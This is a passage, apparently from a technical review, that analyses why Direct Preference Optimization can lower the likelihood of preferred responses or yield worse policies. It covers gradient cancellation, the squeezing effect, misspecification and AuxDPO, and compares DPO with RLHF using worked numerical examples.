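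The maximum-margin solution can be a bad one. In the three-response example, the gap is exactly linear in h, so the result holds without approximation. The vector Φ is (0, 0.4), and the maximum-margin direction is (0, 1), which leads to y3. Moving along (2, 1) would lead to y1, but the margin would grow only 45% as much over the same distance. If each response has its own score, the maximum-margin direction raises y1 and lowers y2 by the same amount, and leads to the good solution. The same implicit bias can therefore lead to a good or a bad minimiser, depending on how the responses share parameters.

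Measurements on larger models show similar cancellation. Sasaki and Sato calculated Φ for five models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters and found that over 90% of its entries were near zero. In the gradient of y+ alone, which SFT follows, between 4% and 20% of entries were near zero. They attribute the difference to tokens that the two responses share, whose contributions cancel. They were trying to explain why DPO changes few parameters rather than why it produces bad policies, and they describe displacement as a separate consequence of the same dynamics.

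The maximum-margin solution depends only on the pairs that are hardest to separate, known as support pairs. To estimate how far training had moved towards this solution, Sasaki and Sato measured how concentrated the gradient weight σ(−m) was across 1,000 pairs. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the 10% of pairs with the most weight accounted for 12% of the total after one epoch and 52% after three. For GPT-2, that share took 1,000 epochs to reach 40% to 44%. Nearly all pairs still counted about equally after one epoch, so in short runs the update may be closer to an average over the dataset than to the maximum-margin direction.

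Very long training produced extreme displacement. On 100 pairs, the average log-probability of preferred responses under GPT-2 Medium fell from −247 after the first epoch to −308 after 1,000, while the gap grew from 12 to 129.

The linear approximation may also fail as a large model moves away from its starting point, as Sasaki and Sato acknowledge. The solution depends on the optimiser too. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reviews evidence that Adam, the basis of AdamW, favours a different maximum-margin solution, for which the size of a parameter change is measured by its largest entry rather than its overall length. In the three-response example, Adam would still move along (0, 1) because the first entry of the gradient is always zero, but in a larger model the two solutions can differ.

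### What the theorems leave out

Treating hidden embeddings as free parameters removes most of the network from the analysis. In a real model, the same weights produce the hidden embeddings of every sequence, so a step on one pair can alter those of unrelated prompts, which the assumption rules out. The score's accurate ranking of UltraFeedback subsets suggests that the simplified theory still captures something important, but this is evidence for the score rather than for each assumption behind it.

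The three theorems also consider one pair at a time. Razin and colleagues show that additional pairs can make the preferred response's probability fall further. This can happen when a response wins one comparison and loses another, but also when the preferences are unrelated. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared updating on isolated pairs with updating on many together. An isolated update also raised the likelihood of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one. With many pairs, the gradients from one pair affected related responses in others and interfered with their updates. The paper suggests this interference as a possible cause of displacement. If so, removing pairs according to their individual CHES would address only part of the problem.

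In later tests, CHES filtering worked better when it removed less of the data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applied it to UltraFeedback with LLaMA-3-8B. Keeping 90% of the pairs gave scores of 8.13 and 13.91 on two measures of alignment, compared with 6.16 and 11.93 for keeping 50%. Both versions beat Cal-DPO, DPO-Positive and DPO with an SFT term. The lighter filter may have done better because pairs with high CHES scores contain useful information, or simply because it left more data. Either way, removing as much data as the refusal experiment needed would be a poor default for general instruction-following.

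In *ComPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that similar pairs contain useful information but that the DPO loss is the wrong way to extract it. They use DPO only on pairs whose two responses have clearly different likelihoods. For the rest, they try small random changes to some of the model's parameters and check whether each change makes y+ more likely and y- less likely. A change must do both to count as an improvement, so one that widens the gap by lowering the probability of both responses doesn't qualify. They then combine the results of these checks into an update. They report better results for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three chat benchmarks, which suggests that the damage comes from how DPO uses similar responses rather than from the similarity itself.

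DPO has improved many models at following instructions, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement in those cases may often be benign. Whether displacement does harm probably depends on how many good responses a prompt has. A request for advice has many acceptable answers, so probability that leaves one may well move to another. A mathematics problem has few correct solutions, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites several papers in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

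Preventing displacement doesn't prevent every kind of damage either. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that models trained using a version of DPO with an SFT term lost ability on some tasks, even though the term largely stopped preferred responses from becoming less likely.

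## The view that pushing down unlikely responses distorts the whole distribution

Razin and colleagues trace displacement to the similarity of the two responses in a pair. Another explanation is that the dispreferred response was already very unlikely. Fixed datasets often contain dispreferred responses that the model would hardly ever write, and DPO makes them even less likely. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) show that this mostly moves probability from the other outputs to the one that was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

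### One gradient step on a softmax

A softmax turns a model's scores, or logits, into probabilities. The gradient of log p_y with respect to the scores is e_y − p, where p is the list of probabilities and e_y is 1 for output y and 0 for all others. A gradient step of size η that lowers log p_y therefore adds η(p − e_y) to the scores. The score of y falls by η(1 − p_y), and every other score rises by η times that output's probability. Among these other outputs, the scores of likely ones rise much more than those of unlikely ones, so the unlikely ones become less probable relative to the likely ones even though their scores rose.

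Suppose there are four outputs and η = 1:

| Output pushed down | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| y4 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.0002 |
| y2 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.0006 |
| y1 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.0011 |

When the step pushes down y4, y1 gains 10 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain comes from y2 and y3, because y4 started with a probability of only 0.001. Two more such steps raise y1 to 0.95 and leave y2 and y3 at 0.04 and 0.015. If the step pushes down y1 instead, all the other outputs gain.

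For a small step, the log-probability of any other output i changes by η(p_i + p_y − Σp_j²). The sum of squares is 0.54 here and approaches 1 as one output dominates. If y is very unlikely, only an output with a probability above about 0.54 can gain. If y is likely, the threshold is lower, because it equals Σp_j² − p_y. Ren and Sutherland prove that y always becomes less likely and that the most likely of the other outputs always gains. They report that the remaining outputs tend to lose probability, and that this trend is stronger when the distribution is peaked and when y is unlikely. A language model's next-token distribution is usually very peaked, because only a few of its many thousands of tokens make sense at any point.

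### Where the two pushes cancel

This calculation leaves out the preferred response. DPO also raises log π(y+), which adds η(e_y+ − p) to the scores. If y+ and y- are outputs of the same softmax, the two changes add up to η(e_y+ − e_y-). The terms in p cancel, so only the scores of y+ and y- change. With y3 as the preferred output and y4 as the dispreferred one, the step above gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.17, 0.23 and 0.0003, so the most likely output becomes less likely and the probability of y3 more than doubles.

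The squeezing effect therefore cannot explain the single-token experiments of Razin and colleagues, where both responses came from one softmax. With Llama-3-8B, the effect should also have raised the probability of "Yes", which was by far the most likely token, but that probability collapsed.

In longer text, the cancellation stops soon after the responses diverge. Take "Please call me tomorrow" as y+ and "Please write a letter" as y-. The two pushes cancel completely on "Please", and on the second word they cancel except for "call" and "write". From the third word onwards, the model predicts from different contexts, "Please call" and "Please write", each with its own softmax. Nothing offsets the downward push on "a" after "Please write", so the most likely continuation in that context gains probability.

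Even this doesn't make y+ less likely by itself. If the model kept separate scores for every context, no step would lower the probability of any token of y+ in its own context, and y+ would become more likely. For y+ to become less likely, the squeeze has to spread from the contexts of y- to those of y+ through shared weights. Suppose the model has the four probabilities above at some position in y+, the preferred token there is y2, and pushes on y4 at similar positions in y- carry over. For small steps, y2 becomes less likely once the pushes that carry over add up to more than 3.4 times its own upward push. A long y- with many similar positions could supply that much, although other positions in y+ would add some upward pushes. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation and leave the interaction of the two pushes to future work.

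### Tracking responses during training

Their experiments measure what happens when all these influences combine. They write the effect of one training step on the log-probabilities of some other response as

Δ log π ≈ −η A K G.

Here G is the gap between the model's predictions and the training target, which sets the direction and strength of the update. K measures how strongly a change to one response's scores affects the other's, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. The analysis assumes that the relative sizes of the effects measured by K stay fairly stable during training.

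Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two small Qwen1.5 models, on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the likelihood of both responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of each, preferred responses to other prompts, random English sentences and shuffled words. During SFT, y+ became steadily more likely. During DPO with the same learning rate, all of these responses became less likely, most of them much faster than during SFT, although y+ rose at first in some runs.

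The order of the declines fits the idea that each push spreads to similar text. y- fell fastest, followed by rephrasings of y-, then rephrasings of y+, then y+ itself. Similarity to y- can't easily explain why everything else fell too, so the researchers looked for the missing probability in the model's top choices. They added up the log-probabilities of the most likely next token at each position along y+. The total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. For a response of 100 tokens, that would mean the typical top token's probability rose from 0.32 to 0.53.

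The rise in this total shows that the distributions became sharper at the positions where DPO directly raises the tokens of y+. Since y+ as a whole became less likely, the top tokens must often have differed from those of y+. The total isn't the log-probability of any response the model might write, because each top token follows the words of y+ and not the earlier top tokens. Mouiche and Bahi later found a similar rise in the model's most confident output.

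Ren and Sutherland suggest that this sharpening explains why some models repeat phrases after DPO, because a model that puts more of its probability on its top choices is more likely to repeat itself. The evidence for this link is weak, since Mouiche and Bahi saw repetition even in models modified to prevent the decline.

Longer SFT before DPO made the later declines faster. The squeezing effect predicts this, because SFT sharpens the distribution. So does the argument by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues that the average log-probability of the preferred responses has little room to rise once the reference policy has been fitted to them.

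Ren and Sutherland's test of the proposed remedy is more informative. They ran SFT on both y+ and y-, so that y- was less unlikely when DPO began to push it down. The probabilities of other responses then fell more slowly, and the top tokens gained less probability. Before DPO, the model trained on both responses won 47% of comparisons with the ordinarily trained model, according to both ChatGPT and Claude 3. It won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude after four epochs of DPO, and 67% and 54% after six.

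Squeezing could explain the odd result that imitating bad answers helps. However, the modified SFT also gave the model twice as many responses to learn from. Each comparison was with an ordinary model trained for equally long, so the win rates don't show whether the remedy works better than stopping DPO earlier.

### Dispreferred responses from other sources

If squeezing matters, pushing down a y- that the model wrote itself should do less damage than pushing down one from elsewhere. One reason is that pushing down a likely output spreads probability instead of concentrating it, as the table shows. Another is that if the pushed-down token is a random sample from p, the average of p − e_y is zero, so the squeezing cancels out over many samples. If the tokens come from another distribution q, the average is p − q. With q uniform over the four outputs, each step raises the score of y1 by 0.45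 on average and lowers the other three.

The effects of real on-policy data don't cancel completely, because labellers choose y- for being worse, and training needs the information in that choice. In offline training, the data also go stale. DPO pushes down a y- that began as a likely response until it becomes unlikely, and pushing it down further then squeezes the rest of the distribution, as it would with any other unlikely response.

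DPO pushes less on pairs it has already separated, but with a small β this weakening comes late. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", meaning dispreferred responses for which the loss is already small. It argues that DPO's weighting often fails to suppress the gradient on these responses. For example, training had already made dispreferred responses vastly less likely in Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia-410M, but a pair with the model's average margin of 1.45 still had a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.50 at the start. On this view, the problem is the unregulated push, not preference optimisation as such. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, similarly describes squeezing as a result of "improperly applied gradient ascent".

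Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, varied the source of y+ and y- separately when they trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics. For on-policy data, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. For off-policy data, y+ was the dataset's own solution and y- came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. GPT-4 then marked answers to test problems out of 5. These are the shares that received full marks:

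| Source of y+ | Source of y- | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The 13B results fit the squeezing account well. The model did worse with an off-policy y- whether y+ was on-policy or off-policy, and both runs with an off-policy y- ended up worse than the starting model. The 33B results fit less well, because an off-policy y- gave better results when y+ was also off-policy. The source of y- also determined what the model could learn from the comparison, since Qwen's mistakes may not be ones that Baichuan2 would make. On-policy data can also make a model less safe. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, models became less likely to refuse unsafe requests after training on pairs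 of responses that the models themselves had generated.

### The gradient-ratio argument

Another argument blames the push on y- for being stronger than the pull on y+. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, wrote the DPO loss for one pair in terms of two ratios, x1 = π(y+)/π_ref(y+) and x2 = π(y-)/π_ref(y-):

L = −log(x1^β / (x1^β + x2^β)).

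The derivative with respect to x2 is x1/x2 times as large as the derivative with respect to x1. Once the margin is positive, x1 exceeds x2, so the loss is more sensitive to y- than to y+. Feng and colleagues concluded that a model trained with DPO learns to avoid bad responses faster than it learns to write good ones. They also used a map of these derivatives to explain why DPO depends so much on the SFT model, which determines where on the map training starts. Their paper contains no experiments.

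Yan and colleagues made the same argument with plain probabilities, using the ratio π(y+)/π(y-). As π(y-) approaches zero, the derivative with respect to π(y-) grows without limit and the derivative with respect to π(y+) vanishes. From this they derived three properties: the likelihood of y- drops drastically, training degrades into suppressing y- alone, and probability disperses to unseen responses.

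The derivatives are correct, but training adjusts probabilities only indirectly, through the parameters that determine the scores. If each response has its own independent score, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores of y+ and y- have the same size, βσ(−m), and opposite signs. In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) accept the argument of Feng and colleagues but note that DPO's gradients are balanced in log-probabilities. The imbalance appears only in probabilities or their ratios.

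In their own example, y+ has a probability of 0.10 and y- has a probability of 0.02, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the probability of y- is five times as large as that for y+. But if the score of y+ rises by a small amount δ and the score of y- falls by the same amount, the probability of y+ rises by 0.092δ while that of y- falls by only 0.022δ, about a quarter as much. The large derivative means that a small change in the probability of y- would alter the loss a great deal, not that a training step will change that probability much.

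Yan and colleagues also argue that reward models do not have the problem, because the derivatives with respect to the two rewards are equal. The same is true of the DPO loss and its two implicit rewards, so the contrast comes from using rewards as the variables in one case and probabilities in the other.

The toy experiment in *3D-Properties* reproduces the decline. A small three-layer network received one of four prompts and assigned probabilities to ten responses. Four were preferred, four were dispreferred and two never appeared in the data. The first eight began at 0.12 each. During 500 epochs of DPO, the probabilities of the preferred responses rose at first and then fell, while the unseen responses gained probability. With all eight starting at 0.12, the best response reached about 0.6 and little probability went to unseen responses. The effects were stronger when Yan and colleagues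 started some responses at 0.02 to imitate off-policy data.

If each response to each prompt had its own separate score, the preferred response's probability would have kept rising. The later decline must therefore come from the layers that the prompts and responses share, and the gradient ratio doesn't explain it. Yan and colleagues themselves use shared tokens and patterns to explain why y+ falls along with y-.

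*AdaDPO* tests the argument differently, by making the two derivatives equal. It multiplies the coefficient on y+ by a ratio that grows as the model separates the pair, capped at 2 in the experiments. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with 16 combinations of learning rate and β for each method. On AlpacaEval 2, AdaDPO's best length-controlled win rate was 48.3% and DPO's was 46.4%, a gap about as large as the reported standard deviation of 1.8. AdaDPO was ahead in 13 of the 16 combinations. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions, it scored 41.5% to DPO's 42.9%, and on MT-Bench the two were level. If the imbalance were a main cause of DPO's failures, removing it should have helped more.

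### Curvature and sharpness-aware training

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, returned to the softmax calculation to find which changes a downward push amplifies. They tracked the residual p − e_y, which is also the gradient with respect to the scores. An upward push on y shrinks the residual, and a downward push enlarges it. Along a direction with curvature λ, a downward step of size η multiplies the residual by about 1 + ηλ, so the residual grows fastest in the directions with the highest curvature.

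In the four-output example, the highest curvature is about 0.33, along the direction that shifts probability between y1 and both y2 and y3. The curvature is only about 0.001 along the direction that mostly changes y4. Pushing down y4 therefore mainly changes the balance among the three likely outputs, as in the table.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) steers training away from regions of high curvature. Before each step, it moves the parameters a short distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss, then uses the gradient from that point. Luo and colleagues show that this helps when training raises a response's probability but worsens squeezing when training lowers it. In the second case ρ has to be negative, so that the gradient comes from a point in the direction that decreases the loss. In a test with three classes, they trained a model to predict class 0 and then pushed down class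 1. The probability of class 2 fell as well, and only class 0 gained. A positive ρ strengthened this pattern and a negative ρ weakened it.

Full SAM nearly doubles the computation needed for training, so Luo and colleagues perturbed only the output layer of language models, which adds almost no computation. With GPT-2 on a question-answering dataset and Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries, this made preferred responses more likely, slowed the fall in probability of dispreferred ones and stopped the most confident responses from becoming more likely. They also report better benchmark results than plain DPO for Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT.

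The changes in log-probability are the stronger evidence, since SAM is a general regulariser and might improve benchmark scores for other reasons. Like Ren and Sutherland's theory, this one treats the upward and downward pushes as separate updates on fixed features, and doesn't describe how they interact in a network whose features are also changing. Luo and colleagues use "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably, although the single-token experiments show displacement without squeezing.

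### What the push contributes

Yan and colleagues tested whether weakening the push on y- always helps, as it would if the push did only harm. They used Flex-DPO, which gives the two responses separate coefficients. On a poem-writing task, they kept the coefficient for y+ at 0.1 and lowered the one for y-. Moderate reductions helped, but below about 0.08 the results no longer improved consistently. They suggest that when the push is too weak, the model behaves as if it were in SFT again and generalises less well.

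Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, object to using the squeezing effect to explain whole training runs, because it describes a single push in a single training step, whereas in DPO the two pushes interact and the model keeps changing. They took the responses written by the final model and calculated, at earlier checkpoints, whether each push on its own would make those responses more likely.

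For DPO on UltraFeedback, the effects of the pull on y+ and the push on y- depended on the prompts. On new prompts of the same kind, most of the change came from the pull on y+, and the push on y- had no clear effect. On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the pull on y+ led towards the endpoints early in training and the push on y- led away from them, but this later reversed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the push on y- may help DPO generalise to unfamiliar prompts.

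The measurement alone doesn't establish a benefit, because an endpoint is whatever the final model writes, good or bad. The endpoints were also greedy responses, made by choosing the most likely token every time. Squeezing makes those tokens more likely, so the squeezing account would also predict a late push towards the endpoints. Better evidence comes from removing the push on y- or the pull on y+ during the phase when it led away from the endpoints. Removing the push early lowered the win rate, and so did removing the pull late. Wang and colleagues conclude that the push and the pull restrain each other.

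In PPO, downward pushes steadily opposed the movement towards the final responses. Wang and colleagues interpret this as keeping alternatives open for exploration. PPO's downward pushes are also less prone to squeezing because they act on responses that the current model has just written.

Wang and colleagues then built a version of DPO that starts with more weight on y+ and gradually shifts it to y-. It won more comparisons on AlpacaEval than standard DPO for all three models they tried, the largest of which was Llama3-8B. AdaDPO does the opposite, putting more weight on y+ as training separates the pair, and the AdaDPO paper also reports gains on a version of AlpacaEval. Because opposite corrections both appear to work, a better benchmark score is weak evidence about whether the problem came from how DPO raises y+ or how it lowers y-.

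## The view that DPO aims at the wrong target when the model cannot fit the reward

The explanations based on similar pairs and on squeezing attribute bad solutions to the path that training takes, so a better optimiser might still find a better solution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* describes a case in which no optimiser can help, because the only policy that minimises the DPO loss earns less reward than the policy training started from. This happens even though the reference policy covers every response equally.

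DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the reward is realisable, meaning that some setting of the network's parameters gives an implicit reward that matches the true one. If no setting does, the model is misspecified. DPO then optimises for the closest match, which may give a bad policy.

### One parameter and three comparisons

The paper's example has three responses, y1, y2 and y3, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, t, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1. At the start t is 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the mean reward is 1. Raising t makes y1 more likely and y2 less likely. The policy can't make both y1 and y2 more likely than y3, although both have higher rewards.

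With β = 1, the implicit rewards are t, −t and 0, apart from a constant that cancels. Each pair of responses would need a different value of t:

| Pair | True reward difference | Implicit reward difference | Value of t that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 minus y2 | −1 | 2t | −0.5 |
| y2 minus y3 | 2 | −t | −2 |
| y1 minus y3 | 1 | t | 1 |

DPO has to compromise, and the compromise depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Suppose the dataset compares y1 with y2 five times, y2 with y3 five times and y1 with y3 fifty times, and that each response wins exactly as often as Bradley-Terry predicts. The derivative of the loss is zero when

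10(σ(2t) − 0.269) + 5(0.881 − σ(−t)) − 50(0.731 − σ(t)) = 0,

which gives t = 0.40. If all three pairs are equally common, the same calculation gives t = −0.43. Both values match the paper's own results. The table adds the policy that maximises the RLHF objective for the true rewards within the same one-parameter family:

| Policy | t | y1 | y2 | y3 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
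| DPO, counts of 5, 5 and 50 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

With the unequal counts, DPO makes the best response less likely and the second-best one more likely. The loss is a convex function of t, so gradient descent with small steps reaches this policy from any starting point. More data with the same proportions wouldn't change the policy. If the first two counts stay at 5, DPO lowers the mean reward whenever the dataset has more than about 18 comparisons of y1 with y3. IPO and DPO-Positive also fail here, though less badly, with a mean reward of 0.97.

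A smaller β widens the gap in mean reward between the DPO minimiser and the RLHF optimum. At β = 0.1 the minimiser moves to t = 4.0, where the policy generates y1 98% of the time and y2 only 0.03% of the time. Its mean reward is 0.98, compared with almost 2 for the RLHF optimum in the same family.

This failure would be hard to notice during training. On the pair that dominates the data, y1 becomes more likely and y3 less likely, as intended, and the average log-probability of the preferred responses across the whole dataset rises by 0.15. Because the policy gets worse here without likelihood displacement, the example doesn't explain why preferred responses so often become less likely in practice.

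### A projection weighted by counts

The paper's Proposition 1 describes what DPO does in general. For each pair, let p* be the true chance that one response beats the other and p the chance implied by the policy. With labels at their expected rates, minimising the DPO loss is the same as minimising

Σ n KL(p* ‖ p), summed over all pairs,

where n is the number of times each pair appears. This follows because the loss differs from the sum only by the entropy of the labels, which the policy can't affect.

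Every reward function is a point in a space with one dimension per response. The implicit rewards that the policy can represent form a surface in that space, which in the example is the line (t, −t, 0). DPO projects the true reward onto this surface. If the true reward is already on the surface and the comparisons link all the responses, the projection returns the true reward whatever the counts. If the true reward is off the surface, the projection depends on the counts.

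This can happen even with good coverage, since the reference policy in the example gives every response a probability of one third. The paper concludes that global coverage is not enough for DPO to find the best policy. This is compatible with the theorem of Song and colleagues, because their bound on DPO's shortfall grows with the error in the implicit reward, and misspecification keeps that error large however good the coverage is.

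The source of the comparisons matters more. In the paper's general set-up, the reference policy generates the responses, so a uniform reference policy would produce the three pairs equally often on average. With equal counts, DPO raises the mean reward. The harmful counts require data from another source, or someone who chooses which responses to compare.

Data from the reference policy also help for a more general reason. When reward differences are small, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, so DPO approximately fits the reward differences by least squares. If both responses in each pair are independent samples from the reference policy, this fit changes the parameters by the same amount as a first-order approximation to the RLHF optimum. For example, with rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0 and equal counts, both give t = −0.05.

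Even with balanced data, DPO can lower the mean reward when reward differences are large, because the logistic function flattens and DPO barely distinguishes a very good response from a good one. Suppose three responses have rewards 10, 1 and 0, the policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^(0.35t), e^t and 1, and all pairs are equally common. DPO with β = 1 then lowers the mean reward from 3.67 to 3.62, a much smaller drop than in the original example.

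### Adding what the policy cannot express

AuxDPO, the paper's remedy, gives the loss extra variables to represent the part of the reward that the policy can't fit. It adds an adjustable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response in the data. Without a restriction, the offsets could explain all the comparisons and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires that

E[δ(x,y) ∇log π(y|x)] = 0,

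where the average is over responses from the reference policy and the gradient is taken at the start of training. Adding such an offset to the reward leaves the RLHF optimum unchanged, to a first approximation. The offsets can therefore absorb only those parts of the reward that RLHF would ignore as well.

In the example, the restriction forces y1 and y2 to have the same offset. The difference between their rewards must then come from t alone, so 2t = −1 and t = −0.5. The shared offset accounts for both being better than y3. AuxDPO gets this answer with either set of counts, and the mean reward rises to 1.20.

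That is still below the 1.42 that RLHF achieves with β = 1. The theory behind AuxDPO treats the policy as a small step from the reference. This is accurate only when β is large, so at β = 1 the theory predicts the step's direction correctly but not its length.

The language models were trained on UltraFeedback and evaluated on RewardBench 2, a set of preference comparisons, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. One measure was ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which the policy scores the preferred response above the other. On RewardBench 2, DPO improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 14% relative to the base model, and AuxDPO by 32%. For Qwen3-0.6B, DPO lowered accuracy by 8% and AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

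The answers that the models generated are better evidence than their rankings of given responses, because a model can rank two responses correctly without being able to write a good one. Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. Although DPO raised overall accuracy, it lowered accuracy in some subjects, including history, where it fell from 38.1% to 32.6%.

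These results show that AuxDPO can help, but it isn't clear that they show misspecification. The model had 8 billion trainable parameters, and the UltraFeedback release contains about 340,000 pairs. If the gradients of all those responses are linearly independent, some change in the parameters can produce any set of margins on the training data, at least under the paper's linear approximation. The model is then misspecified for the set of all possible responses but not for those in the training data. The loss would again have many near-minimisers, and the path of training would determine which one the model reaches.

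Under the same condition, only offsets of zero would satisfy AuxDPO's restriction exactly, so AuxDPO would add nothing to DPO. For large models, the implementation replaces the restriction with a penalty on each batch and includes a term that keeps the offsets from vanishing. The offsets may therefore act as a regulariser by supplying part of each margin, whether or not the model can fit the reward. A run with offsets of the same size but without the penalty would help to distinguish this effect from a correction for a reward the model cannot fit.

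Experiments with fewer trainable parameters fit the theory better. The paper compared DPO and AuxDPO when only some layers were trained, and AuxDPO's advantage was large when training was limited to the last layer or a small adapter within it. Having so few trainable parameters makes the kind of compromise in the example more likely.

### When RLHF has the same problem

RLHF avoids the bad policy in the three-response example because its reward model can learn all three rewards separately. It recovers rewards of 1, 2 and 0 whatever the counts, and the second stage then looks for the best available policy. With an accurate reward model and exact optimisation, RLHF can't lower the expected reward below that of the reference policy, because staying at the reference policy incurs no KL penalty.

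A reward model can be misspecified too. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods when either network is too limited. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and they judge each policy by the RLHF objective under the true reward. The three-response example gives an instance of each combination. Here "limited" means that a policy has only the parameter t, or that a reward model can only give scores of the form (a, −a, 0), and the counts are again 5, 5 and 50:

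| Reward model | Policy | RLHF mean reward | DPO mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Unrestricted | Limited | 1.42 | 0.90 |
| Limited | Unrestricted | 0.90 | 1.58 |
| Limited | Limited | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO do equally well when neither the policy nor the reward model is misspecified, which agrees with the equivalence theorems. They also prove that if only the policy is misspecified, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better. If only the reward model is misspecified, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it never uses the faulty reward model.

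When the reward model and the policy are both misspecified, whether RLHF or DPO does better depends on which rewards each can represent. The two methods perform equally well if the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward. If one can represent everything the other can and more, either method may still do better, because a closer fit to the preference comparisons doesn't necessarily give a better policy.

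So misspecification explains why DPO would do worse than RLHF only if the reward model fits the true reward better than the policy does. Shi and colleagues give a reason to expect this. A reward model has to score a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token in view of everything that might follow. If a response has two tokens, a and b, and its reward is r1(a) + r2(a,b), the best policy chooses the first token with probability proportional to

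π_ref(a) exp(r1(a)/β) E[exp(r2(a,b)/β)],

where the average is over second tokens b from the reference policy. The last factor mixes the reward with the reference policy's habits, so the policy may have to represent something complicated even when the reward is simple.

Fresh samples can help a misspecified policy, but they don't always solve the problem. In the three-response example, online DPO that keeps drawing pairs from its current policy settles at about t = −0.87, with a mean reward of 1.36, close to RLHF's 1.42. As y2 becomes more likely, comparisons between y1 and y3 become rarer and have less influence. However, Shi and colleagues construct another case in which online DPO does no better than offline DPO and both do worse than RLHF. This holds even with a sampling scheme that makes the online DPO gradient approximate the RLHF gradient when the implicit reward is nearly right.

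They tested some of these predictions on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, using another model's scores as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the true reward and a weak policy, while online DPO did better with a weak reward model and a full policy. Online DPO also did better when both were weak, which they attribute to the weak reward model.

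The results agree with the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of the representational limit. In the first comparison, RLHF received the true score of every response, which contains more information than a choice between two. Freezing layers changes how a model learns as well as what it can represent. The DPO runs were also online, so they are weak evidence on whether misspecification is what damages offline DPO.

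Shi and colleagues also cite Xu and colleagues' results on code as support for RLHF's advantage when the reward is accurate. But misspecification alone doesn't explain why the DPO model lost its ability to write working programs, since a policy that can represent the starting model can at least keep that model's abilities.

### Learning a simple reward from limited data

Even when the reward model and the policy can each represent what they need to, the policy may need more data to learn it. Shi and colleagues study the two-token task above with d features for each token, where the reward for the first token depends on only k of them. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but the best policy must also account for the expected value of the second token, which can involve all d features.

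They measure the average squared error in the reward differences on the training pairs. With n comparisons, a reward model restricted to k features reaches an error of order k log(d)/n. They prove that DPO's error can't be smaller than order d/n once n exceeds roughly d². If d is 1,000, k is 10 and n is a million, the two errors are about 0.00007 and 0.001, ignoring constants, so DPO's is about 14 times as large.

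The advantage depends on a method that searches for the best set of k features, which quickly becomes impractical as d grows. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical method, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Its guaranteed error is of order √(k log(d)/n), or 0.008 with the same numbers. That is worse than DPO's 0.001, and the guarantee is also worse, up to constants and logarithms, wherever their lower limit on DPO's error applies. So they prove a statistical advantage for reward learning only with a method that is impractical at scale.

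The result also depends on how the policy represents responses. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the whole response, and the policy's log-ratio is the same sum apart from a constant, both methods must estimate the same weights and need the same number of samples. The proofs cover only two tokens, although Shi and colleagues argue that the intuition extends to longer responses. In their tests with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

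### When the reference policy strongly favours the worse response

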